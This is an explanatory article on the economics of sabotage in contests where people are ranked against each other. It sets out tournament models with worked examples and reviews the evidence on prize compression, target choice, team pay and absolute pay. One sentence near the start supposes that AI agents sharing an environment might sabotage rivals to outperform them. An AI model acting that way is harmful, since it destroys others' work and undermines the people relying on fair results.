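# How to reduce sabotage when competitors are ranked against each other

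## Why does ranking contestants against each other invite sabotage?

In a contest, or tournament, prizes depend on how contestants perform relative to one another. Promotions, sales competitions, patent races, elections and sports leagues are all examples. A contestant can win by doing better or by making rivals do worse. Economists call the latter sabotage and have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in firms that pay or promote employees by rank. They have proposed remedies such as smaller prizes and outside judges. The same problem can arise among AI agents that share an environment and earn rewards for outperforming each other.

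Microsoft, for example, used to have managers grade employees against their colleagues. Those at the top received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economic literature, cites an engineer's account of people openly sabotaging each other's efforts. Much of the sabotage was subtler, with employees withholding information to keep colleagues from getting ahead in the rankings. The technology site BGR quotes the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who wrote that every current and former employee he interviewed named the ranking system as the most destructive process in the company. These accounts are recollections and don't measure how much work was lost.

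### What counts as sabotage

Productive effort is costly work that raises one's own output. The prize gap is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, gave the usual starting definition of sabotage: "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of another". Research on contests uses the word slightly more broadly, to mean a costly act that lowers a rival's performance, or measured performance, in order to improve one's own chance of winning. This includes an employee marking down a rival in a peer review, even though the rival's actual work is unaffected. The cost may be the time the act takes, the trouble of hiding it, or the risk of a penalty.

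Sabotage is harming a rival for one's own gain, which distinguishes it from cheating, punishment and spite. Cheats typically distort their own results, as athletes do by taking drugs, though cheating overlaps with sabotage when someone breaks the rules to harm an opponent. People who punish others are usually enforcing a norm or reacting to unfairness, often without expecting any material gain, and people who act out of spite do harm for its own sake.

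Sabotage can be hard to tell apart from spite. In *Sabotaging a Teammate without Reason* (Zhang and Bayer, 2025), 394 Chinese students played a two-person game in which a player could cut the other's payoff from 98 points to 58. Doing so gained the player one point if the other player was doing the same, and nothing otherwise. Zhang and Bayer described the same payoffs in different ways. Average earnings were 92.24 points when the players were "teammates" and no bonus was mentioned, 88.71 when part of the harmful player's payoff was called a bonus, and 85.00 when the other player was also called a "rival". Only the difference between the first and last figures is clearly larger than chance would produce. It suggests that competitive language can lead people to do harm that the money alone does not explain, so a model based on material incentives may understate the problem.

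### The contest model

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, set out the standard model of a contest without sabotage. Two workers each choose a level of effort, which represents investment in skill over a career. Luck then raises or lowers each worker's output. The firm observes output but cannot tell how much of it is due to luck. The worker with the higher output wins the larger prize, regardless of the margin.

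An extra unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by a small amount, and the value of that amount depends on the prize gap. The worker therefore adds effort until

marginal cost of effort = gain in winning chance per unit × prize gap.

The firm can choose the gap so that the right-hand side equals the value of one more unit of output. Each worker then works exactly as hard as under a piece rate that pays the full value of everything produced. Lazear and Rosen showed that the two schemes are equally efficient for workers who care only about their average earnings. The advantage of ranking is that it is often easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person did. Sales staff, whose output is easy to count, typically earn piece rates, whereas executives compete for promotion. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. Lazear and Rosen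 explained the jump as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work.

All of this assumes that workers can affect only their own output. In the 1981 model, contestants choose how hard to work without knowing who their opponent will be. People competing for a promotion in the same office usually do know, and they can interfere with each other's work. Ronald Dye in 1984 and Lazear in 1989 were the first economists to account for this.

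With sabotage in the model, a contestant's expected payoff becomes

w + p(e, s) × Δ − c(e, s).

Here w is the loser's prize, which the contestant receives in any event, and Δ is the prize gap. The chance of winning, p, depends on everyone's effort e and sabotage s. The last term, c, is the contestant's own cost of both activities. Sabotage rises until

gain in winning chance from one more unit of sabotage × Δ = marginal cost of that unit.

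Contestants will not sabotage their rivals if even a little sabotage would hurt them more than it helps. Otherwise, some sabotage is rational, even without ill will. Lazear concluded that narrowing pay differences somewhat is efficient when rewards depend on relative comparisons.

### A worked example

Suppose two contestants compete. Each one's output equals their own effort, minus the rival's sabotage, plus luck. Each unit of output is worth 6 to the organiser. Effort of e costs the contestant e²/2, and sabotage of s costs s². Near a tie, each unit of lead adds 0.05 to the chance of winning. (This would be true, for example, if each contestant's luck were normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 5.6 units.) The winner's prize is 120 more than the loser's.

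One more unit of effort adds 0.05 × 120 = 6 to a contestant's expected prize. The marginal cost of effort is e, so the contestant chooses e = 6. One more unit of sabotage widens the contestant's lead by the same amount, so it also adds 6 to the expected prize. The marginal cost of sabotage is 2s, so the contestant chooses s = 3.

| Per contestant | Sabotage impossible | Sabotage possible |
|---|---|---|
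| Effort | 6 | 6 |
| Sabotage | 0 | 3 |
| Average output | 6 | 3 |
| Value of output | 36 | 18 |
| Cost of effort | 18 | 18 |
| Cost of sabotage | 0 | 9 |
| Net surplus | 18 | −9 |

Net surplus is the value of output minus the contestants' costs. Prizes are not counted because they only move money from the organiser to the contestants. If sabotage is impossible, a prize gap of 120 is ideal because it leads to an effort of 6, where one more unit of work costs exactly what it is worth. If sabotage is possible, the same gap produces a loss of 9 instead of a surplus of 18. Of this difference of 27, 18 is destroyed output and 9 is the contestants' cost of destroying it. With this gap, no choice of prizes can leave both the organiser and the contestants better off than with no contest.

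The contestants gain nothing by sabotaging each other equally, since each still wins half the time. But neither can profitably stop alone. A contestant who stopped while the rival continued would save 9 in costs but fall 3 units behind, lowering the chance of winning by 0.15 and expected prize money by 18.

More luck in the outcome would not help either. It would make each unit of lead worth less than 0.05, which weakens the incentives to work and to sabotage in the same proportion. If the organiser then widened the gap to bring effort back to 6, sabotage would also return to 3. In this example, the balance between effort and sabotage depends only on how burdensome each is to the contestant.

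### Who gets sabotaged

A saboteur with more than one rival has to choose a target, and usually chooses the strongest. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) explains why. Setting back one rival is useful only if the saboteur also beats everyone else. The saboteur will probably beat a weak rival anyway, so the same amount of damage helps more when it is done to a strong one. Similarly, in a three-way duel, the two worse shots both have reason to aim at the best one, who may therefore not be the most likely to survive.

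Sabotage aimed at the strongest rivals evens out the contestants' chances of winning. Suppose that sabotage reduces a victim's output one for one and that its cost depends only on the total amount, not on who is targeted. If one rival were more likely to win than another, a saboteur could gain by shifting some damage from the weaker to the stronger at no extra cost. Saboteurs therefore keep shifting damage until all their rivals are equally likely to win. As long as every contestant does some damage to every other, each of n contestants wins with probability 1/n, even if their abilities differ widely. In Münster's example with three contestants, one faces costs two and a half times those of the other two and still wins a third of the time. When the differences are greater still, attackers leave the weakest alone, and the strong keep part of their advantage.

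Besides reducing output, sabotage can therefore keep an organiser from using a contest to find the best person for a job. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that abler members of an organisation suffer more attacks and that the most capable may not have the best chance of promotion. In Münster's model a contestant's productive ability alone draws the attacks, whereas in Chen's it is the ability to produce relative to the ability to sabotage, so a capable worker who is also a capable saboteur need not be the main victim.

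Able people may respond by staying away. Suppose that, in Münster's setting with the effort costs of the worked example, effort costs one contestant half as much as it costs the others. That contestant puts in twice the effort and bears twice the total effort cost, but wins no more often than anyone else. Münster shows that in such conditions the least able may be the only people who want to enter, in which case the winner is certain to be one of them. If costs rise steeply enough with effort, however, greater ability is still an advantage. The organiser could also attract able people with a fixed payment for taking part, but the less able would collect it too.

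Those who do enter may work less. The worked example leaves this harm out because sabotage there subtracts a fixed amount, so extra effort is worth as much as before. The harm arises when contestants can see who is ahead. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, modelled three players who compete over two rounds. In the final round, the other players concentrate their sabotage on a leader who is still within reach. If all three start level, nobody wants to become that leader, so in the first round they neither work nor sabotage. In later work, the same two economists added a psychological cost of being a victim and found that contestants might help their rivals early on or deliberately hold themselves back. A laboratory experiment with three-person contests, described by Chowdhury and Gürtler, supports the main prediction. Participants sabotaged the leaders more heavily,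 and the prospect of being sabotaged reduced early work.

Saboteurs do not always target the strongest contestants. Gürtler and Münster find that attacks in an early round may fall on an underdog. Gürtler, in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, finds that a team does best to attack the weaker members of the opposing team. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, find that offering several prizes instead of one can turn sabotage towards weaker rivals. People who are easy to harm also suffer more sabotage. Münster gives the example of new employees, who depend on colleagues for information about the job.

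Sabotage does not always reduce welfare. When people lobby for a government favour, their effort may produce nothing of value, and the fear of sabotage can then do good by discouraging that effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a politician who exposes a rival's lies, which harms the rival but informs the voters. The remedies here are for contests in which the organiser wants the contestants' work.

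### How good the evidence is

Sabotage is rarely recorded because people who withhold a file or slant a colleague's review have reason to hide it, and the firm may see only that output is low. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011) described reliable data on the behaviour as "almost nonexistent". Four years later, Chowdhury and Gürtler found essentially no field studies outside sport except a 1998 survey of Australian employees. In that survey, Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey found that people helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Withholding help is close to sabotage, though a survey cannot measure how much output was lost.

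Most of the evidence therefore comes from the laboratory, as Amegashie (2013) points out in an earlier overview, *Sabotage in Contests*. There, a researcher can set the gap between prizes and the price of sabotage, and count every act. But participants often sabotage by choosing a number that lowers a stranger's score, with modest stakes and no working relationship to lose. Wording also affects the results. Harbring and Irlenbusch found less destructive behaviour when the instructions called it "sabotage". These experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in a firm.

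Sports are useful for studying sabotage because the stakes are real and referees record violations. Researchers have used data on fouls in football, interference between horses, and penalties in judo. But fouls are committed in public and carry known penalties, while sabotage in an office is usually hidden and has no set penalty. Some fouls are also just clumsy tackles, not sabotage.

Field experiments have begun to study sabotage at work. Flory, Leibbrandt and List, in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, examined more than 6,500 calls to donors by over 80 call-centre workers to see how different pay contracts affected cheating and sabotage. Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, hired 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal to pack tomatoes in groups of three. In the groups where workers rated each other, they marked their rivals down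 more as the prize gap grew, as the model predicts. The workers were doing a real trade, and the prizes exceeded a day's wage. But because the researchers designed the contest and gave workers the opportunity to mark rivals down, the experiment cannot show how common such behaviour is in ordinary workplaces.

### Where a remedy can act

The sabotage condition depends on the prize gap, how much a unit of sabotage raises the chance of winning, and the marginal cost of that unit. Every remedy has to change at least one of these. The organiser can change the reward by narrowing the gap or by paying for something other than rank. But in the worked example, narrowing the gap reduces effort as well as sabotage.

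Other changes make sabotage less useful. Contestants who do not know who is ahead cannot target the leader. If the field includes an outsider whom the other contestants cannot sabotage, harming a colleague does not stop the outsider from winning, whereas good work improves a contestant's odds against everyone. A larger field also makes sabotage less rewarding, because the saboteur takes on all the effort and risk of weakening one rival but shares the benefit with all the others. Where contestants rate each other, they can sabotage a rival with almost no effort by giving a false rating. An independent judge removes that option, though contestants may still be able to damage the work itself.

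The organiser can also deter sabotage or limit its reach through penalties, monitoring or physical separation. These measures need not reduce the reward for productive effort. In the worked example, a charge of 6 on every unit of sabotage would stop it and leave effort at 6, if the organiser could detect every unit.

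## How much does a smaller prize gap help, and what does it cost?

The simplest remedy is to narrow the prize gap, which economists call prize compression. An organiser can do this without catching saboteurs or even knowing who they are. When Lazear proposed it in 1989, personnel managers already defended fairly equal salaries as a way to keep the peace among workers, though better workers might resent earning little more than the rest. Lazear's argument for compression does not depend on whether equal pay improves morale.

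When a firm that pays by rank narrows the gap between prizes, workers gain less from winning. If each additional act of sabotage is harder or riskier than the one before, they stop sooner, because the last acts are no longer worth the effort or risk. They also put less effort into their own work for the same reason, so the firm gets less done.

The firm still gains from narrowing the prize gap at least a little. At the gap that would be ideal without sabotage, the last unit of effort is worth exactly what it costs, so losing it does almost no harm, while reducing sabotage is a clear gain. Since only people ranked against each other have this motive to sabotage, a firm could narrow pay gaps among rivals for the same post and leave larger differences between people who do not compete.

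### The best gap in the worked example

In the worked example, a gap of Δ leads each contestant to choose effort of 0.05Δ and sabotage of 0.025Δ. With each unit of output worth 6, the net surplus per contestant is

0.15Δ − 0.001875Δ².

This is largest when Δ is 40, a third of the gap that would be ideal without sabotage.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Average output | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
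| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 120 | 6 | 3 | 3 | −9 |

Widening the gap by 20 produces one more unit of effort but also half a unit more sabotage, so output rises by only half a unit, worth 3. Starting from a gap of 40, the extra effort costs the contestant about 2 and the extra sabotage about 1, which cancels the gain.

Narrowing the prize gap from 120 to 40 turns a loss of 9 into a surplus of 3. The surplus would be 18 if the contestants could not sabotage each other. Of the missing 15, 8 is lost because the contestants work less. With effort at 2, the surplus would be only 10 even without sabotage. The other 7 is lost to the remaining sabotage, which destroys output worth 6 and costs the saboteur 1.

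Sabotage is half of effort at every gap in the table, so compression shrinks both activities without improving the mix.

Narrowing the prize gap works better if contestants are reluctant to do even a little damage. Suppose guilt, or the risk of being caught, adds 2 to the cost of each unit of sabotage. At a gap of 40, the first unit would then cost a contestant at least as much as it gains them, so nobody would sabotage. Effort would stay at 2 and the surplus would rise from 3 to 10. At a gap of 120, the same contestants would each do 2 units of damage.

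Narrowing the prize gap can also fail to reduce sabotage. Chen's 2003 model includes a special case in which sabotage does not depend on the gap, although Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that this requires very restrictive assumptions about production and costs. Sabotage can also stay the same over part of the range of gaps if there is a limit on how much damage people can do. If no contestant in the worked example could do more than one unit of damage, sabotage would be 1 at every gap from 40 upwards. Narrowing the gap from 120 to 40 would then cut effort from 6 to 2 without reducing sabotage. Something similar could happen in a peer review where people already give their rivals the lowest possible mark.

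### Laboratory tests

Experiments confirm that both effort and sabotage increase with the prize gap, but early tests could not isolate the gap's effect. *Incentives in Tournaments with Endogenous Prize Selection* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2005) found more of both when the winner's prize was larger. But the larger prize also increased the total prize money, and people may work harder because they are better paid.

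The two economists' later experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, separated the two influences. One student acted as the organiser and three others as contestants, and each group stayed together for 30 rounds. The organiser chose total prize money of 300 or 600 points and a prize gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192. Each contestant then chose an effort level from 0 to 100 and a sabotage level from 0 to 50, at increasing cost. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit.

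| Change for every 100 points added to the gap | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +29.2 | +11.0 |
| Sabotage | +8.3 | +4.1 |
| Output per contestant | +12.5 | +3.0 |

Contestants responded less to the prize gap than the model predicts, and their effort fell further short of the prediction than their sabotage did. Widening the gap therefore raised output by only about a quarter as much as predicted.

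The smallest gap offered a particularly poor trade-off between effort and sabotage. Compared with flat pay, a gap of 48 raised sabotage by 4.4 units and effort by 7.1, and output was no higher. A gap of 192 raised sabotage by 8.2 and effort by 20.9. Narrowing the gap from 192 to 48 would therefore have removed about two thirds of the extra effort but less than half of the extra sabotage. These comparisons need some caution because the organisers chose the gaps and may have chosen differently in groups that were already behaving well or badly.

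Even flat pay did not eliminate sabotage. In the version with neutral wording, contestants on flat pay chose an average of 5.7 units of sabotage, although it cost them money and could not win them a prize. Some people may sabotage for status.

Doubling the total prize money while holding the gap constant raised effort by 8.9 units and left sabotage unchanged. This suggests that an organiser who wants a smaller gap should raise the losers' prize instead of cutting the winner's, so that contestants see the change as generous. In this experiment, however, the extra output earned the organiser about 71 points, less than the 90 points it paid as its 30% share of the added prize money.

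Contestants also seem to care who is responsible for low prizes. In a 2005 experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch found more sabotage when the organiser had chosen low prizes than when the same low prizes were imposed from outside. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that people feel worse about sabotage when the organiser has treated them well. Contestants may also have been punishing the organiser, who earned less when they damaged each other's output. An organiser who narrows the gap by cutting prizes could therefore provoke some of the sabotage the change was meant to prevent.

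In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had pairs of participants compete at a real task instead of choosing numbers, and varied the payoffs. They too found that sabotage increased with the prize gap, so the result does not seem to depend on using number choices in place of real work.

People who set the prizes appear to understand the danger of sabotage. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, when sabotage was impossible, organisers set up a contest about 85% of the time and most often chose the widest prize gap with the lower prize total. When sabotage was possible, they chose a contest 59% of the time and flat pay 29% of the time. In the remaining cases they offered no contract, so everyone earned nothing that round.

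Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and David Huffman found a similar shift in a 2008 experiment with two contestants, in which an act of sabotage destroyed the rival's entire output. Organisers chose smaller prize gaps when sabotage was possible, and contestants sabotaged less often when the gap was small.

Organisers relied on contests even less in the version of *Sabotage in Tournaments* where everyone in the group could exchange messages, choosing flat pay 60% of the time, usually with the higher total. Contestants worked harder and sabotaged less than without messages, and output per contestant was about 17 units higher. But the improvements in effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when contestants had no future dealings to protect. Flat pay worked well because the group had agreed on it and expected to keep working together. Without those conditions, an organiser who removes the gap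 needs another way to reward work.

### Three points for a win

Spanish football provides a test outside the laboratory, though there the prize gap widened. From the 1995–96 season, a win in the top division earned three points instead of two, while a draw still earned one and a defeat none.

Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that teams responded by starting matches with more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and by committing more fouls. The two economists separated the effect of the rule from general trends in the game by comparing league matches with matches the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards had not changed.

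Del Corral, Prieto-Rodriguez and Simmons (2010) compared the 1994–95 and 1995–96 seasons and found, as Chowdhury and Gürtler report, that leading teams became more likely to have a player sent off after the change. Dismissals were generally less likely when one team was several goals ahead.

Both results fit the contest model. A leading team that conceded an equaliser and drew lost one point under the old rule and two under the new one, so the new rule gave it more to gain from stopping an attack by any available means. A team three goals ahead was unlikely to lose its lead, so another foul would hardly change its chance of winning.

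It is less clear that defending should count as sabotage. A defender who wins the ball cleanly is playing well, and teams may have needed more defenders because their opponents were using more attackers. Fouls are closer to sabotage, since they break the rules and can harm an opponent. But a leading team that faces more determined attacks will probably commit more fouls even if its players are no more willing to foul than before.

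*Sabotage in Tournaments* raises the broader objection that researchers using field data must use proxies for effort, sabotage and output, and cannot observe how burdensome each activity is for the players. The new rule also made a draw worth less compared with a win, so it changed more than the gap between winning and losing. The football studies are good evidence that larger rewards for winning increased both attacking and obstructive play, but they are little help in estimating how much sabotage a firm would prevent by narrowing a pay gap.

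### Which places should earn a prize?

An organiser can also change which places the prize gap separates. Suppose Ana usually produces 10 units, Ben 6 and Carla 2. If only first place earns a prize, Ben has to overtake Ana, and weakening Carla helps him little. If the top two places earn the same prize and last place earns nothing, Ben only has to beat one person, and Carla is the easiest to beat, so he sabotages her rather than Ana.

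In a result Yumoto published in 2003, contestants prefer to sabotage the weakest when there is one losing prize and everyone else gets an equal prize. Able people then have less reason to stay out of the contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that, in a contest with several rounds, this prize structure also gives contestants a reason to work hard early, so that they don't fall behind and become targets. When there is a single winner, contestants instead risk becoming targets by taking an early lead.

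Equal prizes for everyone but the loser are of little use to a firm that has only one post to fill. Huang and colleagues therefore studied three contestants competing for three different prizes, W₁, W₂ and W₃, from highest to lowest. A contestant's expected payoff is

W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × P(first) − (W₂ − W₃) × P(last) − cost of effort and sabotage.

Sabotage can help the saboteur by making them more likely to finish first or less likely to finish last. If second and third place earn the same prize, only finishing first matters, and the saboteur targets the stronger rival. If first and second place earn the same prize, only avoiding last place matters, and under common assumptions about luck the saboteur targets the weaker rival. When all three prizes differ, the target depends on the sizes of the two gaps and on how luck is distributed.

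Under some conditions, each contestant attacks only the weaker of their two rivals, even when first place pays more than second. The two stronger contestants therefore attack the weakest, who attacks the middle one. Nobody attacks the strongest, who also works hardest and so has the best chance of coming first. With a single prize, sabotage in this model often evens out the chances of winning, as it does in Münster's. Huang and colleagues conclude that several prizes can identify the strongest contestant more reliably than one.

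However, this result holds only if the gap between second and last place is large enough, luck follows a suitable distribution, and the burden of effort and sabotage rises steeply enough. Even then, contestants sabotage each other, because the first small act imposes almost no burden on them in the model.

There is little evidence on whether real contestants change targets in this way. In an experiment published in 2008, Harbring and Irlenbusch found that a balanced mix of winning and losing prizes seemed to encourage effort. But each act of sabotage in the experiment hurt every rival equally, so contestants could not choose a target.

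### Which gap workers choose

A firm where people expect to be sabotaged may find it harder to recruit, because workers can choose between employers. To find out how much this matters, Dugar and Kamei let the vegetable packers in their field experiment choose between pay schemes.

Under every scheme, a group of three shared 1,400 rupees. The winner received 600, 800 or 1,000 rupees, and each of the others received 400, 300 or 200, giving gaps of 200, 500 or 800. Each worker had three minutes to pack as many as 150 tomatoes, and the score was the number packed multiplied by a quality rating. Workers tried two of the schemes with different partners and then chose one of the two for a third round. In some sessions the other group members counted and rated each worker's tomatoes, and in others an outside expert did.

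| Gaps on offer (rupees) | Chose the smaller gap when rivals rated the work | Chose the smaller gap when an expert rated the work |
|---|---|---|
| 200 or 500 | 43.3% | 1.1% |
| 200 or 800 | 91.1% | 0% |
| 500 or 800 | 76.7% | 0% |

Almost nobody wanted the smaller gap when an expert rated the work. Dislike of risk or inequality would have made the smaller gap attractive whoever did the rating, which suggests that neither explains the choices workers made when rivals rated them. Workers were also more likely to choose the smaller gap if their rivals had marked down their quality more heavily under the larger gap than under the smaller one.

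Ninety other workers, rated by their rivals, chose between two prize schemes with different totals. The scheme with the smaller gap paid the winner 450 rupees and each loser 300, while the other paid 1,250 and 250. A worker with a one-in-three chance of winning could expect 350 rupees from the first scheme and about 583 from the second, and losing under the second paid only 50 rupees less. Yet 60% chose the smaller gap. When these workers had tried the larger gap, their rivals rated the quality of their packing about 37% lower than the expert did.

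The experiment also indicates how much narrowing the prize gap reduces performance, because the expert secretly assessed the work in the sessions where rivals did the official rating. When the expert's rating decided the prizes, workers scored 73.3 on average with a gap of 200 and 87.1 with a gap of 800, so narrowing the gap would have reduced performance by about 16%. When rivals decided the prizes, the expert's scores were 72.3 and 74.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so narrowing the gap would have reduced performance little, if at all. Workers still packed more tomatoes under the larger gap, but less carefully.

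Widening the prize gap from 200 rupees to an intermediate 500 improved performance by about 9% when rivals did the rating, but had no effect when the expert did. More than half of the workers rated by rivals also preferred the 500-rupee gap to the 200-rupee one. A moderate gap may therefore be worth keeping even where sabotage is possible.

Dugar and Kamei held the sessions with rival ratings and those with expert ratings in different villages and months, so differences between the workers could have affected the comparison. Such differences are unlikely to explain a shift from 91% to zero. A more important limitation is that the workers rated anonymous strangers whom they would not be grouped with again during the assigned rounds. Colleagues who work together for years can retaliate or build trust, and either could change how large a prize gap they will accept.

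## Does paying for team results or absolute performance remove the motive?

A smaller gap between prizes weakens the motive to sabotage, but some motive usually remains unless the gap is zero. Drago and Turnbull proposed in 1991 that firms facing serious sabotage should stop holding contests and motivate people in other ways, according to Chowdhury and Gürtler.

Absolute pay rewards people for their own measured output or for meeting a fixed standard, so a colleague's output doesn't affect their reward. Team pay depends on the group's total output, so people earn more when a colleague produces more. This gives them a reason to help each other as well as a reason not to do harm.

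### Absolute pay

In the worked example, the organiser could pay each person 6 per unit of their own output, the full value of that unit. Each person would then choose an effort of 6, the same as in the contest with a prize gap of 120. Sabotage would earn nothing and leave the saboteur worse off, so nobody would do it. The net surplus would be 18 per person, the most that effort alone can produce. The organiser could keep part of this surplus by lowering fixed pay or charging people to take part.

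Absolute pay also works better than a narrow prize gap when incentives are weak. Paying 2 per unit produces an effort of 2, the same as the best prize gap, but the surplus is 10 instead of 3 because there is no sabotage.

The benefits of paying for absolute performance depend on each worker's reward staying independent of what others do. If a firm raises everyone's quota whenever average output rises, a productive colleague makes the quota harder to meet. If the firm pays bonuses from a fixed budget, a larger bonus for one worker leaves less for the others.

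Absolute pay also doesn't stop people from sabotaging each other for status. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2014 experiment in which Charness, Masclet and Villeval paid participants a fixed wage for doing a real task. Participants performed better when they learned how they ranked. But when they learned their ranks and could also pay to damage each other's results, they put in significantly less effort than when they only learned their ranks.

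Absolute pay gives people no reason to help colleagues, and helping takes time away from their own paid work. *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, a 1993 working paper by Drago and Garvey, predicts that piece rates will therefore reduce helping, especially when people have varied jobs and helping competes with their other tasks. *Helpless in finance* (2009), a survey of finance employees on individual performance pay, found that those who said they did not help co-workers earned significantly more. Other characteristics of people who don't help may partly explain the difference, but it is consistent with helping lowering a person's pay.

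### Team pay and free riding

Suppose instead that n people share the value of everything they produce equally. An extra unit of output is worth 6 to the team but only 6/n to the person who produces it, so each person chooses an effort of 6/n. Economists call this free riding: people work less because they share the gains from their effort with others. The net surplus per person is

36/n − 18/n².

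| Team size | Effort per person | Net surplus per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.48 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.42 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2.88 |

Nobody sabotages a teammate, because destroying a unit of output would take effort and reduce the saboteur's own pay by 6/n. But in a team of twelve or more, free riding does more harm than the sabotage that remains in the best two-person contest, where the surplus is 3. A firm with twelve workers would do slightly better by pairing them off in contests with a prize gap of 40 than by paying them as one team. It would do better still by paying them in teams of two, if it could measure each pair's output.

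Team pay looks better if people can also help each other. Suppose helping costs the same as sabotage, so raising a colleague's output by h units costs the helper h². In a team of two, each person gives 1.5 units of help, and the surplus rises from 13.5 to 20.25. This is more than the 18 under absolute pay, which produces no help. In a team of three, however, the surplus is only 15, even with help.

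Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that free riding can arise with unequal shares as well as equal ones. If nobody can observe individual effort and the members divide exactly what the team produces, no sharing rule can make it worthwhile for everyone to work as hard as would be efficient.

Border (2004), in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. Suppose everyone in a team of ten is working efficiently, and one member considers working slightly less, which would reduce output by an amount worth 1. At the efficient level, the member would also save effort worth almost exactly 1, so only a pay cut of about 1 would deter the slacking. But nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by about 1. These cuts total about 10, but a rule that divides exactly what the team produces can reduce total pay by only 1, the value of the lost output.

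An outside owner can solve this problem by keeping the money when the team misses its target. If luck plays no part, two people working efficiently in the worked example produce 12 units, worth 72. The owner could pay each of them 30 if they reach that target and nothing if they fall short. Each person needs only 18 to make up for the effort of working efficiently, so neither would give up 30 to avoid some of that effort. Holmström saw this as an advantage of firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers over partnerships that distribute everything they produce.

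A team that works efficiently may still miss such a target through bad luck. If each member expects the other to do nothing, neither will work, because reaching the target alone would cost 72. The owner would also gain from sabotaging the team's work, because if the team falls just short, the owner keeps almost 72 instead of 12.

Other solutions avoid withholding money from the whole team. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that if members dislike risk, a contract that punishes all but one of them when output is low can sometimes produce efficient effort. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can also solve the problem by ranking its members' efforts, even if the ranking is imprecise. But a ranking could bring back the motive for sabotage if members can affect each other's positions.

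Free riding is less serious when team members can see how hard their colleagues work and expect to keep working with them. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of research on incentives, explains that members can then put pressure on each other, so an employer can use team pay to motivate them at lower cost.

### Why organisations still rank people

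Absolute pay avoids both sabotage and free riding in the worked example, but it can make workers' pay depend on luck. When the whole market falls, for example, even a skilled trader may lose money. Comparing traders with each other cancels the effect of the market. As Chowdhury and Gürtler note, Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1990 that relative pay can be worthwhile for this reason when workers dislike risk and their results tend to rise and fall together.

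The size of the benefit depends on how much luck the workers share. Suppose that pay depends on a worker's own output minus λ times a colleague's output, and that ρ is the correlation between their luck. Compared with absolute pay at the same rate, the variance of pay is multiplied by

1 − 2λρ + λ².

The variance in pay is smallest when λ equals the correlation ρ. Setting λ this way removes 81% of the variance if the correlation is 0.9, but only 9% if it is 0.3. Paying for the full difference between the two workers (λ = 1) is riskier than absolute pay whenever the correlation is below 0.5.

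Even a small weight on a colleague's output creates a motive to sabotage. In the worked example, with a rate of 6 per unit, a weight of λ would lead each worker to choose 3λ units of sabotage. A weight of 0.3 would therefore lead to 0.9 units of sabotage and reduce the surplus from 18 to 11.79. Removing 9% of the variance in pay is unlikely to justify losing about a third of the surplus.

An employer can often remove the effect of shared luck without making colleagues compete with each other. A bank can compare a trader's results with a market index, which the trader's colleagues cannot sabotage. A retailer can compare a shop with similar shops in other towns.

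The ease of ranking, which Lazear and Rosen emphasised, matters most when absolute measurements are unreliable. Fleckinger and colleagues model an employer who can always tell which of two workers did better but sometimes mistakes two poor performances for two good ones. When workers who try hard perform well half the time and their luck is unrelated, a contest is cheaper than individual bonuses only if the employer makes this mistake more than two thirds of the time when both perform poorly. With a correlation of 0.4 between the workers' results, the threshold falls to about 59%. The model leaves out sabotage, so in practice the employer's measurements might have to be even worse to justify a contest.

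A contest can also reassure workers when performance is a matter of opinion. An employer who promises bonuses for good work can save money by denying that the work was good. With a fixed prize, the employer has to pay someone, so they gain nothing by giving everyone a low rating.

These advantages are weak when luck mostly affects each worker separately, output is easy to count, or an outside benchmark is available. Team pay is particularly suitable when each person's effort makes a colleague's work more productive. Fleckinger and colleagues give the example of two retailers with complementary products, where promoting one product also brings in customers for the other. If the retailers sell the same product, one may take customers from the other, and relative pay can make each take this harm into account.

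### Does pay affect how much people help?

In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) found that promotion incentives in their Australian survey discouraged employees from helping each other but led them to put more effort into their own work. Piece rates and profit-sharing appeared to have little effect on helping.

According to the working paper, 839 employees at 23 workplaces returned usable answers to the survey in 1988. They rated how often fellow employees refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery, so they did not have to judge their own helpfulness. Of the 723 people in the main analysis, 405 answered "never" and 63 answered "frequently" or "very frequently".

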